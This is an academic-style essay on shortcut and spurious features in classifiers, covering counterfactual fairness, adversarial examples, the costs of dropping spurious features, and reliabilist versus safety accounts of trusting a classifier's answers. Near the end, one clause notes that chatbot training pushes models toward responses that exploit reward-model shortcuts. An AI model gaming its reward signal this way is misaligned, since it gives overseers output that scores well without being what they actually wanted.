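An editor can replace a director's name without changing anything else in the review. Race and gender are among the features that people most want classifiers to ignore, and it is much less clear what editing them would mean. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposes that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

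P( Ŷ(A=a) = y, given X = x and A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A=a′) = y, given X = x and A = a )

Here A is the group, X is the other information about the person, and Ŷ(A=a′) is the prediction after an intervention that sets the group to a′. The "but-for" test in American law is similar. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's description of the test, which is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes.

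Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what a counterfactual about race would change. In their example, a university rejects Nora, a Latina applicant. Whether it would have admitted her if she had not been Latina depends on what race is. If race were a biological trait like eye color, a model could change it and keep everything else about Nora the same, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that view as scientifically outdated. Skeptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and political power created racial categories, and on that view Nora's race cannot be separated from her position in society.

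Their other objection concerns which facts about Nora should stay the same. An intervention on race keeps fixed only what race does not affect, so someone has to decide whether race affected where Nora grew up, which school she attended and how she did on the entrance exam. If it did, the other Nora may have different grades; if not, only the race box on her application changes. The classifier could accept one version of Nora and reject the other.

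*Counterfactual Fairness* anticipates part of this criticism. Researchers already run experiments that randomize the names on job applications, and the paper interprets these as interventions on one aspect of race, "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart object that we cannot say what an employer perceives without first saying what race is.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends the experiments on slightly different grounds. They change a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself, and are compatible with social constructivism. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* accepts that tests of discrimination are possible, but says that each test needs a theory of what race is and another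 of what fair treatment would be. Both papers agree that data alone cannot supply these judgments. They differ more on how much has to be settled before a test is worth running.

For classifiers, Weinberger's defense supports a fairly narrow claim. If swapping the name on a résumé changes a program's decision, the program responds to the name, and that may be enough to show discrimination. If the decision stays the same, the program could still be responding to an address, a school or club membership, so it would be premature to report that it does not respond to race. The generated chest X-rays that varied a patient's sex have a similar limit, because they change how the body looks in the picture but not, for example, which patients doctors choose to X-ray.

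### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see the features discussed so far, but image classifiers also respond to patterns that nobody notices, as *adversarial examples* show. These are images with tiny alterations, usually invisible to people, that make a classifier give the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations exploit patterns that really do predict the label, whereas many researchers had considered adversarial examples a malfunction.

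They treat a feature *f* as a function that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, it is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the most harmful small alteration δ:

useful: E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0  
robust: E[ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

To find out whether useful but non-robust features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to some other class, then gave it that class as its label. A picture that looks exactly like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabeled pictures and tested it on normal ones:

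| Training images | CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs visibly look like will call every normal dog a cat. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the invisible patterns often outweighed the visible ones. Ilyas and colleagues say that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other feature that predicts equally well.

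Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, reply that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They made images that contained only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways. One method used labels, and another trained networks to restore images corrupted by noise. With only non-robust features from Tiny-ImageNet, a network trained with labels reached 65% of its normal accuracy, while a network trained to restore images reached only 14% of its own. With only robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts that belong to one way of learning. But they had extracted these features from networks trained with labels, which favored training with labels in the comparison. A pattern may also be a real difference between cats and dogs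 but help little in restoring a noisy image.

Whether to use such patterns is a practical question in medicine. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist small alterations, which rely mainly on robust features. These are accuracies averaged over the classes, on normal test images and on versions with noise, blur and other damage:

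| Network | Tissue slides, normal | Tissue slides, damaged | Retinal scans, normal | Retinal scans, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Mainly robust features | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on where a hospital will use the network. The robust network did best on damaged images, except for pneumonia X-rays. But training a network to withstand small pixel changes may also prepare it for noise directly, whichever features it uses. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, and the damage was artificial. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks even on undamaged photographs, and it identifies a set of test images where robust networks do better. Any two networks will each do better on some images, so such a set proves little without the paper's separate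 evidence about the mechanism.

None of this settles whether a pattern that humans cannot see is a wrong reason for a classification. It is a wrong reason if the right features are the ones people use. But Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that some birds see colors humans cannot, and that those colors are real properties of a mate's feathers. Buckner contrasts them with *artifacts*, which are informative but come from the way an observer or instrument processes the scene. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light is, but there is no flare in front of the camera. On a cycling route in Germany, flickering sunlight in one forest reliably gave Buckner a visual migraine, whose shimmering pattern predicted the forest perfectly but was not part of it.

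Buckner suggests two ways to tell them apart. One is to ask whether changing the feature changes anything else in the world, as treating the migraine would not change the forest. Buckner admits that this test may be too strict. It would rule out most symptoms, since suppressing a cough does not cure pneumonia. The other is to look for the same pattern with many different methods, much as Li and colleagues did with four kinds of training. If different networks kept finding the same pattern in tissue slides from different laboratories, it could be a sign of disease that no pathologist has noticed. A mask drawn by pathologists would leave that pattern out, so core accuracy would penalize a network for using it.

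## Should a shortcut that keeps working count against a classifier?

If most cows really stand on grass, a classifier that uses the ground may keep its advantage for years. A score that gives no credit for this will favor a less accurate classifier, one that is 11.2 points less accurate in the cow and camel example. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much accuracy is lost and what else people need from the classifier's answers.

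### What dropping a spurious feature can cost

In that example, as in the noisy regressions of Kaushik and colleagues, the spurious feature adds information that the core features lack. But Khani and Liang show that dropping a spurious feature can raise the error even when the core features determine the answer exactly. Their simplest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious feature s that depends on nothing else:

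y = 2z₁ + 2z₂  
s = z₁ + αz₂

Suppose the training data contain a single example with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so that s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly, and the analysis assumes that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, that is a weight of 2 on z₁, with a sum of squares of 4. With s, a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s fits equally well and has a sum of only 2. Writing out s shows what this second model predicts for new examples:

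prediction = z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂

The model now has a hidden weight of α on z₂, although the training example held no information about z₂. The true weight is 2, and the model without s gives z₂ a weight of 0. Dropping s therefore raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4, because α is then closer to 2 than 0 is.

Adding a third core feature shows why some groups gain and others lose from dropping s. Let all three true weights be 2, and let s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. After training on one example in which only z₁ is nonzero, the model with s has a hidden weight of 2 on z₂, which is correct, and −2 on z₃, which is worse than no weight. Dropping s therefore hurts predictions for cases that differ mainly in z₂ and helps those that differ mainly in z₃.

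Khani and Liang also prove that the relationship between the spurious feature and the label is not enough to determine whether dropping the feature will help. For almost any list of their values, dropping the feature would help with some core features and hurt with others. This includes balanced data, in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

They tested the idea on CelebA by training small networks on 1,000 labeled photographs to tell whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One version also received a separate input stating whether the person was wearing earrings. These are averages over 50 runs:

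| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Dropping the input lowered average accuracy by one point and raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. The groups that lost accuracy, in which earrings and lipstick go together, make up two thirds of the photographs. Worst-case counterfactual accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.5%, but only because the second network had no earrings input to change. That network could still have used the earrings visible in the photographs.

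In the other main experiment, Khani and Liang trained a simple classifier on 500 labeled examples to detect toxic comments. Replacing 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a neutral token lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. It also narrowed the gap between the identity terms with the highest and lowest accuracy, from 70.1 points to 28.4 on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 on harmless ones.

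Accuracy changed most on comments containing the word "gay", rising by 19 points on harmless ones and falling by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of the loss on toxic comments may be unavoidable, since the same wording can be toxic about one group and harmless about another, and a classifier can't distinguish the two without the group term. The labels are also imperfect. Someone had marked "username is gay" as toxic, so a classifier that correctly called it harmless would be counted as wrong.

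Dropping one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In a regression with two spurious features that overlap in the training data, Khani and Liang show that each gets a weight of 2/3, and that removing one raises the other's weight to 1. On CelebA, they compared a network that received hair color and earrings as extra inputs with one that received only earrings. Without hair color, worst-case accuracy under changes to the earrings input fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, and accuracy on people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The effect is small, but a tester who edited only hair color would have missed it and seen only an improvement.

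Much of the accuracy lost by removing a spurious feature comes from having too little data. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the feature shrank as the number of training examples grew. Unlabeled data can also help. Khani and Liang had the model with the spurious feature label 50,000 more celebrity photographs, then trained a second model on those labels without the earrings input. The second model reached 83.2% accuracy, recovering most of the lost percentage point, and still correctly classified 58.7% of the people wearing only earrings. This was better than their theory had predicted, since the second model was expected to copy the first one's answers, including its mistakes on that group. On the toxic comments, the same method recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

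### When the cost is small or disappears

The training that Singla and colleagues used to raise core accuracy on ImageNet had no measurable cost in standard accuracy. They tried its two parts, the noise and the penalty, separately as well as together:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% | 12.12% |
| Noise outside core regions | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% | 11.49% |
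| Penalty on sensitivity outside core regions | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% | 12.37% |
| Both | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% | 8.97% |

The combination also raised standard accuracy by 0.58 points, but the four ordinary training runs varied by more than that, so the safer conclusion is that accuracy did not fall. The networks tended to overfit to the noise, and the team got a better balance by leaving it out of randomly chosen batches. The networks therefore still trained on many intact backgrounds, which may help explain why they did not lose accuracy.

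Core accuracy is measured with the same kind of noise used in training, so some of the 11.84-point gain may only reflect familiarity with that noise. But a general tolerance for noise should also have raised spurious accuracy, which fell by about 3 points. The team skipped the usual random alterations to training images and did not aim for the highest possible accuracy, so the result may not hold for the best networks.

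The loss of accuracy can also disappear when we measure it on different data. Suppose cows and camels both stand on grass half the time, but a website mostly keeps photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Ignoring the ground lowers accuracy by 11.2 points on the website's photographs. There is no such loss among animals in general, because the ground is unrelated to the species and both the majority vote and the head classifier are right 80% of the time.

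Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove a result of this kind. Among predictors that are counterfactually fair, so that a person's protected class, such as race, makes no difference, take the one with the lowest loss on the biased training data. It also has the lowest loss of any predictor, fair or unfair, on data without the bias if one of two conditions holds:

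- The class and the label are linked because both influenced who entered the data, and each label is equally common in the biased and unbiased data.
- The class and the label are linked because the class and the other information about a person influenced who entered the data.

The proof assumes that the link is purely spurious, as Veitch and colleagues define the term, and that nothing else in the model influences the class. The website meets the first condition, including its requirement about how common the labels are. If only a tenth of animals in general were cows, the head classifier would still be right 80% of the time, but a program that always answered "camel" would be right 90% of the time.

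The guarantee does not cover errors in the labels. Suppose a program predicts whether people will commit another crime, and the training labels record only crimes that were reported and prosecuted. If race affects reporting and prosecution but not crime itself, the labels are wrong more often for some racial groups than for others. No predictor trained on these labels is guaranteed to be the most accurate at predicting actual crime.

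Anthis and Veitch checked their results on census data about income, adding an artificial protected class and creating each kind of bias themselves:

| Source of bias | Biased data, ordinary predictor | Biased data, fair predictor | Unbiased data, ordinary predictor | Unbiased data, fair predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class and label affect selection | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Class and other information affect selection | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
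| Errors in the labels | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |

In the first row, fairness appears to lower the score by 1.6 points on the biased data, but it raises the score by 0.9 points on the unbiased data. The fair predictor also improved when the labels contained errors, though it stayed almost 5 points below a predictor trained on unbiased data. The experiment illustrates the theorem but cannot show how often real data meet the theorem's conditions. If grass is good evidence of a cow in the countryside as well as on the website, ignoring it will reduce accuracy in both places.

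### Letting the core features supervise the shortcut

A classifier can rely on the ground more in some places than in others. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) describe a method for working out how much to rely on it in each new place, without new labels. They call a feature *stable* if its relationship with the label is the same in every source of data and *unstable* if the relationship changes. In the photographs, the head is stable and the ground is unstable.

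Suppose that a new collection of photographs has no labels, and that the ground matches the animal in only 10% of them. The head classifier first guesses the animal in every photograph. Among those with grass, a tenth show cows, so it guesses "cow" in

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

of them. That figure is too high because the head classifier mistakes some camels for cows, but its error rates are known from training. If ε₁ is the share of cows that it gets right and ε₀ the share of camels, the correction is

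P(cow, given grass) = ( P(guess is cow, given grass) + ε₀ − 1 ) ÷ ( ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 )

This gives (0.26 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.10, the true share. The classifier has learned, without seeing any labels, that grass now points to a camel. (The published algorithm uses the stable classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no guesses.)

The last step combines the evidence by adding log-odds:

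log-odds of cow = log-odds from stable features + log-odds from ground − log-odds of cow overall

With the head and back as stable features, the classifier again uses the ground only when they disagree, but now interprets it the opposite way. It is right in 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 92.8% of the new photographs, compared with 67.2% for the original majority vote and 80% for the head classifier. In theory, given enough photographs, a classifier could learn what the ground indicates even from a stable feature barely better than guessing.

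The method depends on three assumptions. The stable features must be informative in the new place, and their relationship with the label must be the same there. If cows were much rarer in the new collection, a cow-like head would be weaker evidence of a cow, and the correction would use the wrong figures. The stable and unstable features must also be independent among examples with the same label. This assumption would fail if blowing sand made the animals' heads harder to see.

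Eastwood and colleagues use coin flips to show why the method needs some assumption of this last kind. Let S and U be two independent flips. One label is "yes" when both are heads, and another is "yes" when S is heads and U is tails. S predicts both labels equally well, and the unlabeled data look the same in both cases, but heads on U makes "yes" more likely for the first label and impossible for the second. No method could distinguish the two cases from S and unlabeled data alone.

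On artificial data where the stable feature was right 75% of the time and the best possible accuracy was 90%, the method reached 89.2%. Ordinary training reached only 9.9% because the unstable feature's relationship to the label had reversed. The method did almost as well (88.6%) on data that broke the independence assumption, though the explanation for this is only tentative. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it beat ordinary training on every style, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. Most of the 6.4-point gain came from its stable classifier, before any adaptation. On medical images from different hospitals, all the methods did about equally well.

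Scores based on edited pairs can miss the advantage of a classifier that adapts. After adapting, this one is right on both grounds in only 64% of photographs, the same as the original majority vote, because the ground still determines its answer whenever the head and back disagree. In the new collection, however, the original vote fails and the adapted one does best. To detect this difference, a tester would have to change the ground in a whole collection and let the classifier adapt again.

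### Is a high rate of correct answers enough?

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say why the process works. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares reliable beliefs to the readings of a thermometer, which anyone can check from outside. A classifier's reliability is its accuracy in actual use, so on this view a shortcut counts against a classifier only if it lowers that accuracy.

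Vandenburgh argues that this is too weak a standard for trusting a classifier. Suppose you look at a clock that shows 8:14, and it is 8:14, but the clock stopped some time ago. Your belief is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right, but most philosophers would say that you do not know the time. According to a popular account, your belief lacks *safety*. A belief is safe if it is also true in all similar situations in which you would hold it. Yours is not, because if you had looked a minute later, you would have read 8:14 again and been wrong.

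A court that blames a company for a crash because it runs 80% of the city's buses fails in the same way. Another company could easily have caused the crash, and the court would have reached the same verdict. Vandenburgh thinks a shortcut is more like this case than like the broken clock. Reading a clock is a good method that happened to be used on a broken clock, whereas a classifier that uses a shortcut depends on luck every time.

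He connects this to what people do with a belief. The percentage of buses is not enough to justify punishing the company or ending the search for witnesses, and a common explanation is that both require knowledge. He concludes that we should accept a classifier's answers without further inquiry only if we are in a position to know that they are correct.

Safety is a property of single answers, so the majority vote's correct answers can be sorted into safe and unsafe ones. In 64% of photographs, the head and back both indicate the right animal. If a camel had stood in the cow's place, with the same blur, the vote would have changed to "camel". In another 27.2%, the head and back disagree and the ground happens to favor the right answer. A camel in the same place would also have been classified as a cow. So 27.2 of the vote's 91.2 percentage points of accuracy are unsafe, while all of the head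 classifier's 80 are safe. The safe answers are the same ones that earn credit for contrast consistency, so Vandenburgh's argument gives a reason to care about that score.

The result depends on treating the blur as fixed. If the same animal with a different blur counts as a similar situation, the head classifier's answers are unsafe too, because any head might have looked misleading. Vandenburgh has no formula for deciding which situations are similar, but he explains why counting changed pixels does not work. A patient who stands a few centimeters to the left produces a very different X-ray, even though the situation is very similar. And if a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the classifier receives the same image as it would for the sick patient in a very different situation.

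Safety also allows some use of irrelevant features. In one of his examples, the correct answer is x, which is 0 or 1, and a program calculates x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1. The program answers 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When x is 1, changing y from 0 to 1 moves the result from 1 to 1.3, so an explanation method could reasonably highlight y. But y never changes the program's answer, which is always correct.

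### What reliabilists can reply

Reliabilists do not have to trust every classifier with a good test score. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe *computational reliabilism*, a version of reliabilism for computer models. It requires formal checks and benchmark tests, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and the confidence of relevant experts. The COVID-19 networks of 2020 would have failed the tests under varied conditions, since their accuracy fell sharply on images from other sources. A reliabilist could therefore have rejected them without a view on which parts of an X-ray a classifier should use.

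Reliabilists can also ask about the accuracy of narrower kinds of answer. The majority vote is right 91.2% of the time overall, but someone who sees that the animal is standing on sand can use a more relevant figure. When the vote says "cow" on sand, it is right in

(0.15 × 0.64) ÷ (0.15 × 0.64 + 0.85 × 0.04) = 74%

of cases. A reliabilist who uses this figure has a reason to doubt the answer, and it comes from counting errors. The difficulty is that someone has to think of separating the photographs by ground, and the true accuracy of "the process" depends on how finely we divide the cases.

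Another reply, from the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, brings the two views closer together. According to Grote and colleagues, he holds that a belief-forming process has to be reliable only in a limited range of situations around the actual one, though the range must be wide enough to rule out an accidental match between input and answer. This requirement resembles safety and raises the same question about which situations count as similar.

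Grote and colleagues also argue that safeguards such as a history of proper use and the confidence of experts support trust in a model only when people in the field agree on how to use it. Machine learning often disrupts that agreement, as in the dispute over how much weight judges should give to risk scores. People who rely on computational reliabilism may then be assuming the standards they hoped it would provide.

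### Where the two views lead to different decisions

The practical difference depends on what happens to the spurious feature after testing:

| Classifier | Ground matches 85% of the time | Ground matches 10% of the time | Someone chooses the most harmful ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of C1, C2 and S | 91.2% | 67.2% | 64% |
| The same vote, adapted to each source | 91.2% | 92.8% | 64% |
| Follow C1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

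(The last column assumes that the person changes single photographs after the second classifier has adapted.)

When the ground keeps matching the animal, a reliabilist will choose the majority vote, and rejecting it means 112 more mistakes per 1,000 photographs. Vandenburgh discusses a similar classifier that identifies gulls by the water behind them. He grants that it could be very reliable, but says it fails the safety test because it would also call a warbler on the water a gull.

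Vandenburgh's treatment of another case makes this less clear. He says a program that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 can still give safe answers where SARS is very rare, because only possibilities with a high enough probability count as nearby. If warblers almost never appear on water, a warbler there would seem just as remote, and the gull classifier's answers would be safe too. He suggests treating the bird and the background as independent because one can change each separately, but being able to create a situation does not make it likely to occur.

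The two views may therefore recommend much the same thing when a shortcut is stable. Vandenburgh's standard is for accepting an answer without further inquiry, and someone who doubts that the vote meets it can still use the vote's answer as one piece of evidence. Establishing that the shortcut is stable is harder. Held-out data from the same source cannot show this, and comparing several sources may not help either. Binkyte and colleagues warn that if all the training sources share the same misleading link, methods that look for stable relationships may select that link. Regularly labeling a small sample of new cases would give more direct evidence.

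Both views reject the majority vote once the ground no longer matches the animal, but they can disagree before that happens. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the next source will be the one in the middle column. The vote's expected accuracy is then 83.2%, compared with 80% for the head classifier, and it stays higher until the chance reaches 47%. A reliabilist who goes by expected accuracy would use the vote. Vandenburgh would object at a much lower chance, because a one-in-three chance makes the reversal a nearby possibility for every answer that depends on the ground.

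Expected accuracy also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the reversal happens at one hospital, nearly all of the extra errors affect that hospital's patients, and its staff may have no reason to expect them. A developer who cares about this would check accuracy on the worst plausible source as well as the average.

Relying on core features does not fully protect a classifier against change. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where many early symptoms lost their value for diagnosis as the virus mutated. Some differences between places are also worth using. In a simulated hospital example, Binkyte and colleagues distinguish quirks in how a hospital records measurements, which a model should ignore, from differences in hospital policy that affect whether patients return. A model that ignored everything specific to a hospital would lose the useful information about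 policy along with the quirks.

If someone can choose the ground in each photograph, worst-case counterfactual accuracy predicts performance in use, and the head classifier does better. Khani and Liang prove for their regressions that a model using the spurious feature always has higher error in this situation, even when it has lower error on ordinary data. The reliabilist and Vandenburgh agree in this case that the shortcut counts against the classifier, because manipulation makes the shortcut unreliable in actual use.

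They may still disagree about how likely manipulation must be before a shortcut counts against a classifier. Vandenburgh does not ask for a classifier that nobody could ever fool, since a skilled liar can fool even a careful listener and someone could paint a mule to look like a zebra. Such tricks matter if they are likely where the classifier is used. A hospital can reduce the risk by controlling who has access to its images, but a social media company cannot control what people post, and a chatbot's training continually pushes it toward responses that exploit the reward model's shortcuts.

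A classifier can be manipulated even if it uses core features. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) points out that a model that uses symptoms depends on nobody intervening on them. Fever is a good reason to suspect an infection, but a traveler can lower it with a pill before an airport check. The features most worth protecting, whether core or spurious, are those that people can easily change without changing the label.

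Accuracy is least able to settle whether a shortcut counts against a classifier when people are owed a reason for its decisions. Vandenburgh argues that people can reasonably object to a decision about them that rests on the wrong features or ignores their own situation. In Sen and colleagues' credit example, a rejected borrower might accept low income as a reason but not age, and no one could tell from a record of accurate decisions which of the two the lender had used.

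The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a 1987 death penalty case that Anthis and Veitch cite. It ruled that a racial disparity in outcomes was not enough to prove discrimination, and required evidence that race had played a part in the decision. Changing a single feature and observing the classifier's output comes closer to providing that evidence than comparing error rates does, though the doubts about what it would mean to change someone's race still apply.

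Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may affect the outcome and still be an unfair basis for a decision. Someone has to judge fairness separately, and knowing the correct causal graph will not resolve disagreement about it.

Refusing to use a feature can also give people a fair complaint. Someone who writes a harmless comment can fairly complain if a program removes it for containing the word "gay". But when Khani and Liang hid the word from the classifier, it let through much more abuse, and the targets of that abuse can fairly complain too. Neither version distinguished insults from harmless mentions well enough to treat both groups acceptably.
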